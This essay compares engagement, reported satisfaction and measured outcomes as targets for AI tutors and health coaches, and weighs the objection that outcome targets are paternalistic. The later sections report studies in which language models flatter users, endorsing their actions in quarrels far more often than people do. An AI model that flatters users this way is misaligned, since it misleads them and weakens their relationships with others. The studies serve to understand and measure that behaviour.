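# Health and learning outcomes as targets for AI systems, and the objection from paternalism

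## Engagement, satisfaction and outcomes as three things to aim for

An outcome target is a measurable change in a person's health, knowledge or conduct that a developer tries to bring about with an AI system, regardless of how the person reports feeling about it. Examples include a higher exam score, lower blood pressure, more steps walked in a week, and a larger share of days on which a patient takes the prescribed pills. Chatbot developers more often use measures that are more readily available. They track how much people use the product, or ask whether they liked it, and adjust the system to raise those numbers.

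In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that companies offering language models should provide at least one mode, which users could choose, built for long-term well-being instead of approval of the next reply. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, propose making human flourishing a technical target. Both groups raise the main objection to their own proposals, which is that they are paternalistic. Paternalism means interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without consent, for that person's own good.

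Engagement is how much people use a system, measured in time, messages or return visits. Reported satisfaction is what users say they think of a system or an answer, through ratings, thumbs up or surveys. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI writes that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, which is something like an outcome. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and it wants to measure usefulness over the long term, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

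Return visits are still engagement, and the case for counting them depends on the inference that people come back to what helps them, but people also come back to slot machines. "Having done what you came for" is closer to an outcome but may not be one. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants to prepare for a hard conversation with a boss and gets a pep talk, so as to walk in feeling confident. The user has that confidence when the chat ends, but someone would have to follow up to find out how the conversation with the boss went.

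### Maya and Tom

Two invented people show how far the targets can diverge. The first, Maya, is tired and wants to pass an exam in the morning. Late in the evening, she gives an AI tutor a practice problem and asks for the finished answer.

Tom has high blood pressure. His doctor has prescribed pills and a change of diet, and an app coaches him on both. Tom understands the risk of a stroke about as well as anyone without medical training can. He would rather skip the pills and keep eating the way he does now.

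A tutor built for satisfaction gives Maya the answer, and she taps the thumbs-up. One built for engagement probably also offers to do the next problem. One built to raise her score on an unaided test, meaning one she takes without the AI system, holds back the last steps and asks her to try them, which she may well resent at eleven at night. For Tom, an app built for satisfaction stops mentioning his pills. One built for engagement chats with him about recipes, and one built for outcomes keeps bringing up the pills until his readings fall.

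Blood pressure and competence, unlike ratings, are non-experiential outcomes, meaning they can change while the person's experience stays the same. If Tom's upper reading fell from 150 to 140 millimeters of mercury (mmHg) overnight, he would most likely feel nothing. Maya can feel the same satisfaction at having understood a problem whether or not she could solve the next one alone. In *The Desirability of the Good*, Reichlin (2025) makes this point about health in general. Being healthy brings no ordinary pleasure, and people may not notice that they are healthy until they fall ill. He quotes a physician's description of health as "life lived in the silence of the organs". Because Tom cannot feel his blood pressure change, he can rate how the app treats him but can say little about whether it works.

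Some outcomes are experiences. Relief from chronic pain, for example, is usually measured by asking the patient. Patients who answer are describing their own condition, not the product, so their answers measure an outcome rather than satisfaction. The distinction is less clear for some of the measures that Anderson and colleagues favor, such as regret weeks after a conversation, because someone who regrets following advice is partly judging the adviser. The dispute over paternalism is sharpest when the outcome is not an experience, because a developer can then truthfully claim success while the person truthfully denies having noticed any benefit.

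### Where a target can sit

Much of a chatbot's manner comes from preference-based training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer has a language model write several replies to the same prompt and asks people which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from those choices to score any reply. The usual formula gives the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B as 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores, so equal scores mean even odds and a wide gap means near certainty. The language model then writes many new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score is the reward, the number that a training method tries to raise. The reward need not measure what people like. Laukkonen and colleagues observe that the mechanism does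 not depend on any particular value system. It would also work with exam results if someone could supply enough of them fast enough.

A developer can therefore put a target in the training reward. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used a measure of satisfaction. Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, and do so for about one message in a thousand. The Meta team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, then gave its score a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, beside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. In live tests, the lighter weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the heavier one by 28%. The team had picked hearts partly because they were linked to engagement. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher.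 This correlation does not show that hearts bring people back, but a concern with retention still helped to decide what the model learned, through a signal that appears to measure only satisfaction.

An outcome is harder to use in this way because training requires a score for each reply now, and Tom's stroke, if it comes, may be ten years off. Anderson and colleagues describe three ways around the delay, each more demanding than the last. Developers can score single replies for features that psychologists link to later well-being, such as helping someone tolerate an ambiguous situation. They can train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, and use the prediction as reward. Or they can ask people weeks later how things went, and train on comparisons between whole conversations. Only the third method uses the later result itself. The first two use proxies,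 quantities that a developer optimizes in place of the thing that matters. Proxies are exposed to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target.

A developer can also leave the reward unchanged and put the target in the tests before release. Han and colleagues propose using the heart predictor this way too, alongside other checks, to stop versions that would do worse. Across ten versions of Meta's model, the predictor's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a sequence that runs from automated tests of mathematics, coding and chat, through safety checks and hands-on trials by experts, to an experiment with a small number of users. That experiment compares thumbs up and down, side-by-side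 preferences and patterns of use, so the last test before release measures satisfaction and engagement. An outcome test at the same point would look more like a medical trial: some students get the tutor, others do not, and both groups sit an exam unaided. Such a test is slow and expensive, but it does not require anyone to put an outcome score on every reply.

After release, managers watch a product dashboard. Its figures influence which features they keep and whether the app sends an evening reminder, even if nobody retrains the model. OpenAI's interest in whether users return daily, weekly or monthly is an example of this monitoring. Anderson and colleagues point out that retention goals and usage-based prices reward continued interaction even when the better outcome would involve less of it.

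The remaining place is the payment contract, which the US government is now trying on a national scale. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans. Under its ACCESS program, a ten-year test with a start date of July 5, 2026, organizations that use technology to help patients manage chronic conditions earn full payment only if enough of those patients reach set health targets. CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of lowering blood pressure by 10 mmHg or reaching a guideline goal. For pain, depression and anxiety, the measures are questionnaires that patients fill in. According to Mondaq's *CMS ACCESS Model Update*, at least half of an organization's patients must reach their targets in 2026–2027, and the threshold rises with each year of participation. CMS lets each organization choose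 its method. If Tom were a patient, his refusal would make it harder for the organization to earn full payment.

The target can differ across these four places. A company might train its tutor on thumbs-up ratings, check it before release on a mathematics benchmark, judge its product team by how many minutes each pupil spends using it, and sell it to schools with a promise about exam scores. Its claim to be "aiming at learning" would then be true mainly of the sales contract.

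### What an outcome target assumes about a good life

Choosing Tom's blood pressure over his opinion as the target can look like taking a side in an old philosophical dispute about well-being, meaning what is good for a person in itself and not just as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* follows Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* in sorting theories of well-being into three groups.

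Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give you any experiences you liked, such as those of writing a great novel, without your knowing that you had written nothing. If only experience counts, you lose nothing by plugging in for life, and many people find that hard to believe. A hedonist also has to say that Maya's mistaken feeling of mastery is as good for her as real mastery, while it lasts and leaving aside its consequences.

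Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. This explains why life in the experience machine would be lacking, since people want to write a novel and not just seem to write one. Many add that the desires must be informed, because people want some things out of ignorance. Even informed desires can produce awkward cases. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns, and some philosophers accept that counting grass would then be the best life for her.

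According to an objective-list theory, some things are good for a person whether or not that person wants or enjoys them. Reichlin's examples are health, knowledge, autonomy, achievement, friendship and aesthetic experience.

Although health and knowledge appear on that list, someone can build a system to improve them without holding an objective-list theory. A stroke brings pain and takes away enjoyments, so a hedonist has reason to prevent one. It also wrecks most of the plans a person is likely to have, which gives a desire theorist a reason too. Both can value health and knowledge as means, and nobody supposes that a blood pressure reading of 140 is good in itself. Some objective-list theorists also leave these two goods off the list. *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (Fletcher 2013) proposes a list of achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect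 and virtue. On that view, health and knowledge matter for what they make possible, much as they do for a hedonist.

Maya wants to pass. If the finished answer leaves her less able to do so, all three families can count it as a disservice, and the remaining question is an empirical one about how people learn. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of the values it intends for its models, makes the answer in a similar case depend on what the user wants. Reliance is acceptable if it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation changes if they have said they want to get better at programming.

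Tom's case is harder because he is not mistaken about how to get what he wants. If he skipped his pills because he believed they did nothing, a desire theorist could say that correcting him serves his own wish to stay well. But he knows the risk and prefers his dinners. A hedonist would weigh the pleasure of the meals against what the risk of a stroke takes away, and Tom's preference does not settle which is greater. A desire theorist would give his informed preference great weight, although one who counts desires over a whole life must also count those he would have if he later suffered a stroke. An objective-list theorist who includes health would say that he loses something of value even if he never minds, though pleasure or autonomy might make up for it. Defenders of the endorsement constraint reply that nothing makes Tom's life go better in itself unless he values it.

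Fletcher argues that objective-list theories don't deserve their reputation for being more paternalistic than other theories of well-being. He imagines an ascetic who shuns pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul. A hedonist must say that pleasure would still be good for this man, which overrides his own view of his life as much as any objective-list theory would.

Even a settled theory of well-being would not determine what the app may do. Fletcher notes that even if something would be good for you, it does not follow that others may foist it on you. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a highly elitist view of the good life is compatible with a strict ban on paternalism. Someone could think that Tom is making a serious mistake about his own life and still think that the app should stop mentioning the pills when he tells it to.

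## How far reported satisfaction departs from real benefit

The case for outcome targets depends on evidence that people don't reliably prefer what helps them. If they did, developers could train on ratings and would have little use for outcome targets, and Maya's thumbs-up for the finished answer would be good evidence that it was best for her. Ratings can be useful to a developer even when they are inaccurate. If every user of a tutor overestimated what they had learned, the developer could still use their ratings to identify the better version, as long as the version that taught more was rated higher. The damaging error is when people prefer the version that helps them less.

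### Felt learning and tested learning

In the fall of 2023, nearly a thousand students at a large high school in Turkey practiced mathematics with a chatbot, a more restricted chatbot, or only their textbooks and notes. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) examines how the students then performed without the chatbots. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes the setup. The trial included about fifty classrooms in grades nine to eleven, and its four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session, the teacher went over a topic at the board, the students worked through practice problems with the help assigned to their group, and then everyone took an exam on similar problems without laptops, books or notes. Both the practice and the exam counted toward class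 grades.

One chatbot, GPT Base, was GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, with only an instruction to act as a math tutor. The other, GPT Tutor, looked the same but had hidden instructions that teachers had designed. It gave hints one step at a time instead of answers, and its prompt included the correct solutions so that it would not invent wrong ones.

During practice, students with GPT Base earned grades 48% higher than the textbook group, and students with GPT Tutor earned grades 127% higher. On the exam, which students took without either tool, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group.

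The chat logs show that most GPT Base students simply asked for the answer and copied it. According to the Hechinger Report, GPT Base solved only about half of the problems correctly, and its method was wrong 42% of the time. Copying and GPT Base's errors could each have lowered the exam scores, and the trial cannot fully separate their effects. Models have become far better at mathematics since 2023, so a repeat today would remove most of the errors, but students would still be tempted to copy.

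The students did not notice the loss. Those with GPT Base thought they had learned as much as their peers, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam than they had. Both groups were wrong, but a developer choosing between the two chatbots based on these impressions would probably still have chosen GPT Tutor, which was the better one. The same impressions would have misled a principal deciding whether either chatbot was an improvement on the textbook.

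The more damaging error occurred in a physics course at Harvard. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared polished lectures with active learning, in which students spend much of the class working on problems themselves. According to Harvard University's *Lessons in learning*, the class ran normally for eleven weeks. In the twelfth, the researchers sent a random half of the students to an active session and the other half to a lecture on the same material, then swapped the groups in a later class. After each class, the students took a 12-question multiple-choice test and rated their agreement with statements such as "I feel like I learned a lot from this lecture".

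Students scored higher after the active sessions but felt that they had learned more from the lectures. Each group tried both methods, so a difference between the groups is an unlikely explanation. Deslauriers and his colleagues think that students take the extra effort of active learning as a sign that they are learning badly, while a fluent lecturer makes the material seem easy. A department that chose its teaching methods by these surveys would have chosen the one that led to lower scores.

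Studies of other classrooms partly support this. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 77% of students in courses with little group activity agreed that they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in courses with a lot. But *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomized trial in which students also tried both methods, found that medical students believed they had learned more in the active sessions and rated those sessions more enjoyable. The researchers suggest that people with a degree and a year of medical school may be better judges of their own learning. The Harvard students may have become better judges too. Deslauriers says that overall course evaluations rose in every Harvard course that he and his colleagues converted to active learning, which suggests that the students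 surveyed after a single class had not yet seen the results.

Effort also seems to lower the ratings that students give to AI help. *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (Choi, Phung and colleagues, 2025) reports two small trials in an online programming course for master's students. Students who were stuck on a problem could press a button for a hint written by GPT-4, then mark the hint helpful or unhelpful. In the first trial, which had 34 students, some got hints alone, while others also got an optional question about their own work, either before or after the hint. In the second trial, every student got a question before the hint. Some were asked only what the bug might be, and the rest were also asked what the bug did and how they might fix it.

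Students wrote more thoughtful reflections but liked the hints less when the question came before the hint. The same happened when the question was longer and more directed. The researchers conclude that training educational AI to satisfy its users can undermine deeper learning.

That goes further than their data. Students in all the groups did equally well on the problems right after a hint, and nobody gave them an unaided test later, so better reflections are only a proxy for learning. The low ratings may also have been justified. In the first trial GPT-4 did not receive what the students had written, and the researchers noticed that some hints missed the students' main concern. A student who has just explained where they are stuck is likely to notice that. But in the second trial GPT-4 did receive any reflections that students wrote, and those with the longer question still gave lower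 ratings.

### When a tool raises both

The best counterexample is *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), by two economists at Middlebury College. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. A randomly chosen group could use any AI tool and had ChatGPT open in a browser tab, while the rest could use only traditional resources such as Wikipedia and the college library. Everyone then took a short test without help. About a week later, they took another test and wrote a second essay on the same topic, again without help.

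The students with AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test, where the others averaged 56.3%. That difference is 0.28 standard deviations, which would move a student from the middle of the class to roughly the 61st percentile. A week later, when they no longer had the AI, they still scored 3.9 points higher, or 0.21 standard deviations. Graders also rated their unaided essays higher. These students found the learning task 11% more enjoyable than the others did, so satisfaction and benefit rose together in this case.

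At the end, Contractor and Reyes asked the students to estimate how much AI had changed their test scores, or would have changed them. Those who had been allowed to use it came close to the measured effect, while those who had not been allowed to use it guessed too high. So the undergraduates with some experience of the tool judged its effect on them about correctly, unlike the Turkish students.

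How the students used the chatbot probably explains much of the difference. The undergraduates used it mostly to explain concepts, while most of the Turkish students asked it for answers. Contractor and Reyes classified 61% of the AI users as working with the tool, 9% as having it do the work, and 27% as doing both. Those who had it do the work turned in better essays that day but had no advantage in the essays they wrote alone a week later. This comparison is weak evidence by itself, because the students chose how to use the tool and the 9% may be only about seven people, but it fits the Turkish result.

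The time limit also matters. Both groups studied for about the same time on average, so students could not use AI to finish early, as they might at home. Those with access spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. The chatbot seems to have relieved them of some tedious work while leaving them the part that taught them something, so it is not surprising that they enjoyed it. Even if students dislike effort, some improvements in teaching can be pleasant, so a developer would also be wrong to treat poor ratings as a sign of rigor.

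### Advice and flattery

Learning is fairly easy to check with exams, but advice about a marriage or a job can't be checked that way, and people may act on it long before they can tell whether it was good. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), people from a representative British sample of 2,302 talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, careers or relationships. Of those who did, 75% later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the follow-up came two weeks later, and the figure was still 60% for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations. Yet the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over casual conversation.

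People who follow advice do not necessarily like it, but they do show confidence in it, and here that confidence came with no measurable benefit. Two weeks is a short time for a career change to show benefits, however, and many people with an ordinary problem may have had little room to feel better. The result is a reason not to count acceptance of advice as success, but it is not evidence that the advice was harmful.

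Flattery is a more serious problem because the feature that pleases people may also harm them. Researchers use the term sycophancy for language models' tendency to agree with and validate their users excessively. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common it is. They gave 11 models thousands of personal questions and counted, among replies that took a clear position, the share that endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. One set of 2,000 questions came from a Reddit forum where users describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged the user to be in the wrong in all of these cases, but the models sided with the user 51% of the time.

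Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of flattering replies. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were at fault. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges. Those who got flattering replies felt more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined quarrels and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize, put things right or change their own behavior, by 28% and 21% in the imagined quarrels and 10% in the real ones. But they rated the replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were more inclined to return with similar questions.

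Participants also couldn't tell that they were being flattered, and developers can't learn from ratings about a fault that raters don't notice. In the preprint that preceded the journal article, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people who had talked to the flattering chatbot described it as objective, fair or honest about as often as people who had talked to the critical one described theirs.

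The size of the effects is harder to interpret. According to the preprint, one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The difference between them therefore reflects both flattery and scolding, and some people presumably rated the critical chatbot lower because it was unfair to them. The team had tried neutral replies, but participants often read those as approval. In the real conflicts nobody knew who was at fault, so less willingness to apologize was not always a mistake. Much of the benefit of an apology also goes to the other person, who does not rate the chatbot.

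Cheng told Stanford University (2026) that she worries about people's social skills because AI makes it easy to avoid friction that can be good for a relationship. An experiment with only one conversation can't show whether those skills decline. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks and included a comparison that the earlier experiments lacked. Every other day, three groups discussed a personal matter with a chatbot that either affirmed their views, set out several perspectives without taking sides, or challenged them. A fourth group used no chatbot.

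People with the flattering chatbot consistently felt better understood and found the conversations more helpful than people with the neutral one. But they ended up slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They saw others just as much as before and were no more open to the possibility of being wrong. The difference in social satisfaction is small, and the researchers had listed that measure in advance as exploratory, so they had no firm prediction to test. Still, the two reports of satisfaction moved in opposite directions, and a survey only about the chatbot would have missed the slight decline in satisfaction with other people.

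In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and chose one to continue with. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6% of them. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to cite objective advice, so people seemed to know roughly what they were choosing. Feeling understood is pleasant, and a hedonist would count it as a benefit while it lasts. But a developer who treats the choice as a judgment of the advice's quality is making a mistake.

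Anderson and colleagues cite Luettgau's trial and Cheng's experiments to support their proposal for a well-being mode. Both studies give reason to measure something other than approval, but neither tested a system built to improve well-being, so they don't indicate whether such a system would succeed.

### Satisfied patients

Doctors were debating whether patient satisfaction reflects good care long before chatbots existed. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used national survey data on about 52,000 American adults, who had rated how well their doctors listened and explained things, and their care overall. Compared with the least satisfied quarter, the most satisfied quarter were more likely to enter a hospital the following year, spent about 9% more on prescription drugs, and had a 26% higher risk of dying over the next few years. One possible explanation is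 that doctors who want to please their patients agree to tests and treatments they would be better off without.

But the study was observational, so serious illness may explain some of the link between satisfaction and death. Seriously ill people are more likely to die, and they also see their doctors more often, may get more attention from them, and may be more grateful for it. Fenton's team adjusted for the patients' health and habits as recorded in the survey, but that may not have been enough to rule out this explanation.

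Most of the other evidence points the other way. Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013) reviewed 55 studies of patients' experience of care and found that better experience generally went with safer and more effective treatment, and with patients following agreed treatment more closely. Patients who trust a doctor and understand the explanation may be more willing to take their medicine. These studies were also mostly observational, and a question about whether the doctor explained a medicine is narrower than one about overall satisfaction. The medical evidence gives a developer no good reason to expect that pleasing patients will harm them, but it does suggest that the useful questions are specific ones about things patients can know.

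### Where a rating can be trusted

People can judge for themselves the results of much of what they ask an AI system to do. Anderson and colleagues accept that training on preferences works well when users can judge success at once, for instance whether an answer followed their instructions or whether the code runs. Someone who asks for a shorter version of an email can read it and tell whether it will do. Measuring outcomes for such requests would take extra work and add very little information.

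Reported satisfaction is unreliable when the benefit arrives after the rating, or when people have to work for the benefit and take the effort as a sign of failure. Maya's late-night problem has both features. A developer could address the delay by asking her again after the exam, when she would know whether the tutor had helped her pass. Her answer would still be a report of satisfaction, but a far better informed one. The rise in Harvard's course evaluations suggests that some people change their minds once they see results. Waiting would help less with Tom. He will be no better able to feel his blood pressure next year, so someone has to measure it with a cuff.

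A developer can also test whether ratings track benefit for a given kind of task. It can try two versions of a system on a sample of users and check whether ratings and an independent measure of benefit favor the same version. If they do, the developer can keep using ratings for similar tasks, which costs much less than measuring benefit directly. If they don't, collecting more ratings will only make it more confident in the wrong version.

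## Learning as a target

A developer who can't trust ratings can try to train an AI tutor to improve learning itself. But nobody can observe learning directly, so the developer has to turn it into a number in several steps, each of which leaves something out.

### From an ability to a reward

Suppose Maya's exam is on quadratic equations. She needs to be able to solve equations she hasn't seen before, without help, tomorrow and preferably next year. The exam tests that ability with perhaps ten questions, so a lucky selection can raise her mark without improving her ability. The mark also arrives too late to show which of the tutor's replies helped, because by then she has read her notes, asked a friend and slept badly. For training, the developer wants a signal within minutes, such as whether she solves the same problem on a second try.

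Marks also depend on how hard the questions are. Test designers handle this with item response theory, which estimates students' abilities and questions' difficulties together from a large set of answers. Its simplest form uses the same formula as a reward model, but replaces the scores of two replies with the student's ability and the question's difficulty. A student whose ability is one unit above the question's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering correctly. Fuller versions also allow for lucky guesses.

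The quick signal and the later test can favor different replies. Suppose Maya has got a problem wrong, and the tutor can give her either the answer or a hint before she tries again. In this invented case, students who get the answer succeed on the retry with probability 0.95 and on a later unaided test with probability 0.50. For students who get the hint, the figures are 0.70 and 0.65. The developer rewards a mixture of the two results, with weight w on the retry and 1 − w on the later test:

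- Giving the answer earns 0.95w + 0.50(1 − w) = 0.50 + 0.45w.
- Giving the hint earns 0.70w + 0.65(1 − w) = 0.65 + 0.05w.

The two rewards are equal when 0.40w = 0.15, which makes w = 0.375. Above that weight, training pushes the tutor toward giving answers.

| Weight on the retry | Reward for the answer | Reward for the hint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.650 |
| 0.3 | 0.635 | 0.665 |
| 0.375 | 0.669 | 0.669 |
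| 0.4 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.700 |

With a weight of 0.4 on the retry, the developer cares more about the later test, but the tutor still learns to give the answer because the answer's lead on the retry (0.25) is larger than the hint's lead on the later test (0.15). Giving the retry no weight would fix the example, but real developers have reasons to give it some.

### Choosing hints for a million students

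Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, had to choose such a weight for CK-12, an American nonprofit that offers free online courses. When a student gets a practice question wrong, CK-12's system shows one piece of help that experts wrote in advance, such as a hint, a paragraph from the lesson or a definition, and the student tries again. For several months the system picked the help at random, about 23.8 million times across six science courses, so the researchers could compare the results. They then programmed it to show the help with the highest estimated reward for each question.

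The system's designers said they wanted to promote knowledge and engagement, neither of which the software can observe. They settled on a reward of 0.4 × success on the retry + 0.6 × the student's estimated ability. They estimated ability with item response theory, using the student's first answers to all the questions in the practice session, including those after the help. They included the retry partly to keep students engaged.

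On one biology question about proteins in cell membranes, the two parts of the reward favored different kinds of help. A detailed paragraph led to 77% success on the retry, and a one-line hint about the prefix "mono-" led to 69%. But students who saw the hint ended the session with a higher average ability estimate (0.195 against 0.088), so the hint earned the higher combined reward, 0.394 against 0.363. With a weight above about 0.57 on the retry, the paragraph would have earned the higher reward. More than 900 students saw each kind of help, but the difference in ability could still be due to chance.

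That uncertainty is the statistical argument for keeping success on the retry in the reward. A student's ability estimate depends on a whole session, so one hint has little influence on it. Across the six courses, the choice of help made a statistically significant difference to retry success for 70.5% of questions, but to estimated ability for only 11%. The biology averages imply that telling the best help from the worst would take roughly ten times as many students using estimated ability as using the retry. The researchers therefore trained on the combined reward only for questions where it clearly favored a different piece of help. For the rest, which were the majority even with data from a million students, they trained on the retry alone.

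For the 178 biology questions where the help did affect ability, the researchers estimated that training on the retry alone would give 67% success on the retry and an average ability estimate of 0.250. Training on ability alone would give 61% and 0.332. The mixture weighted 0.4 and 0.6 would give 64% and 0.332, recovering part of the retry success with no visible loss in ability.

The researchers then tested the trained system against help chosen at random in more than 166,000 live practice sessions. In biology, the share of sessions in which students reached the goal of ten correct answers rose from 67.6% to 71.2%, and results improved in the other five courses too. Some of the improvement came from dropping bad help, since much of what the experts had written worked no better than showing nothing. Tailoring the help to each student added almost nothing; among about 7,500 pieces of help,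 the researchers found a significant benefit in only four cases. But most of the questions tested recall, and students' later performance was measured within the same session, so the results don't show whether they remembered the material for longer.

### Khanmigo and the next question

A chatbot's developer can't list every possible reply in advance and try each one on 900 students, so Khan Academy tests changes to its whole AI tutor, Khanmigo. According to *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026), Khan Academy's main measure for practice exercises is next-item correctness, which is whether a student who has used Khanmigo on one question gets the next question in the exercise right without it.

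The team usually sends some conversations to a changed version of the tutor and others to the existing one, waits a week or two, and keeps the change if the measures improve. It ran more than 40 experiments in five months, which together raised next-item correctness by 10%. Single changes raised it much less. In one experiment, the team gave the tutor data on how well each student had mastered the skills that an exercise builds on, and instructed it to review the weak ones with a worked example. Next-item correctness rose by 2.7%, with a margin of error of 2.5%.

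The team assumes that a good tutor gets students to think, that thinking builds skill, and that skill improves standardized test scores. Its experiments cover only the early part of that chain, because the next question tests the same skill in the same sitting. The measure also leaves out students who ask for help again. If a new version of the tutor led weaker students to ask again more often, fewer of them would be counted, and the percentage could rise even though nobody had learned more. Assigning conversations at random doesn't prevent this, because the students drop out afterward. The measures also vary with who is using the platform. They improved over Thanksgiving and Christmas, which the team attributes to greater motivation among students who practice during holidays.

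The team also tracks how often Khanmigo gives away the final answer before a student has submitted one, but lowering this rate does not necessarily mean that students learn more. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 in practice conversations cut the rate by 97%, but the team does not list next-item correctness among the significant changes in that experiment. Another change cut the rate by 86% and was followed by an 18% drop in cognitive engagement, the team's measure of whether students are thinking or just asking for answers, probably because students who no longer got the answer kept asking for it.

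Some students also learn to coax the answer out of the tutor. Udeshi and colleagues report that whenever they make this harder, students quickly find new ways to do it, and some of the improvement disappears after launch. A one- or two-week experiment therefore partly measures how a tutor performs before students adapt to it.

Students can do the same with the tutor in *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2025), which was built for a university course in discrete mathematics. One part of it highlights mistakes in a student's written proof. The other is a chatbot told to ask guiding questions instead of giving solutions, but a student who keeps demanding the answer can get it. The researchers gave a random half of 148 students access after the first midterm and the rest access after the second. While only the first group had access, it averaged 99.6% on homework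 and the second group averaged 96.6%. Their scores on the second midterm did not differ significantly.

A trial of this size could have missed a modest effect on exams, and homework scores had little room to rise. But students do homework with the tutor's help, so their homework scores partly measure that help. A company contracted to raise homework scores would have succeeded here, and the university would have learned little about what its students could do alone.

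### Practicing on simulated students

Experiments on real students are slow and expensive, and training a tutor may require reactions to many thousands of explanations. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a chess tutor on a simulated student instead. Each round starts with a bad move that a real player made in an online game. The tutor writes some advice, the simulated student reads it and picks a new move, and a chess program scores how much better the new move is. The reward is based mainly on this improvement, but low scores for accuracy about the board or for teaching style reduce it.

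The simulator imitates human mistakes well. Versions adapted to individual players predicted those players' moves 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 when the researchers asked it to imitate them. The team trained the tutor using a general version based on the games of 100 players.

The adapted simulators' reaction to teaching is harder to trust. After reading advice, they switched to the right move 91% of the time, but the researchers had no record of how the real players responded to advice. Instead, the researchers had a language model write the advice and a chess program supply the right move, and trained the simulators to choose that move after reading the advice. They then tested the simulators on the same skill. Real players may be much harder to teach, so a tutor that has practiced only on these simulators may have little experience with students who resist advice.

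The core reward also corresponds to a weight of 1 on the retry, because the simulated student tries the same position again and never faces a later test. A tutor could do well on the retry by naming the best move, although the score for teaching style may discourage this. Eight competitive players preferred the resulting tutor to the version without this training. They judged 90.5% of its responses free of misleading errors, up from 75.7%, and rated its guidance 3.31 out of 5, up from 2.99. The researchers present this as a proof of concept and leave remembering and forgetting over many lessons to future work. The ratings are expert opinions about explanations, and nobody checked whether learners played better chess.

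### What the trials found

Trials with real students are too slow to guide weekly changes, but they can show whether the quick signals correspond to actual learning. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial that makes this comparison directly. It involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools who were using Eedi, an online mathematics platform. When students got the first question in a unit wrong, some received a prewritten hint for that mistake and others chatted with a tutor. The chats were randomly assigned either to a human tutor working alone or to one who approved or changed messages drafted by LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching.

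| Help after a mistake | Right on the retry | Right on the first question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

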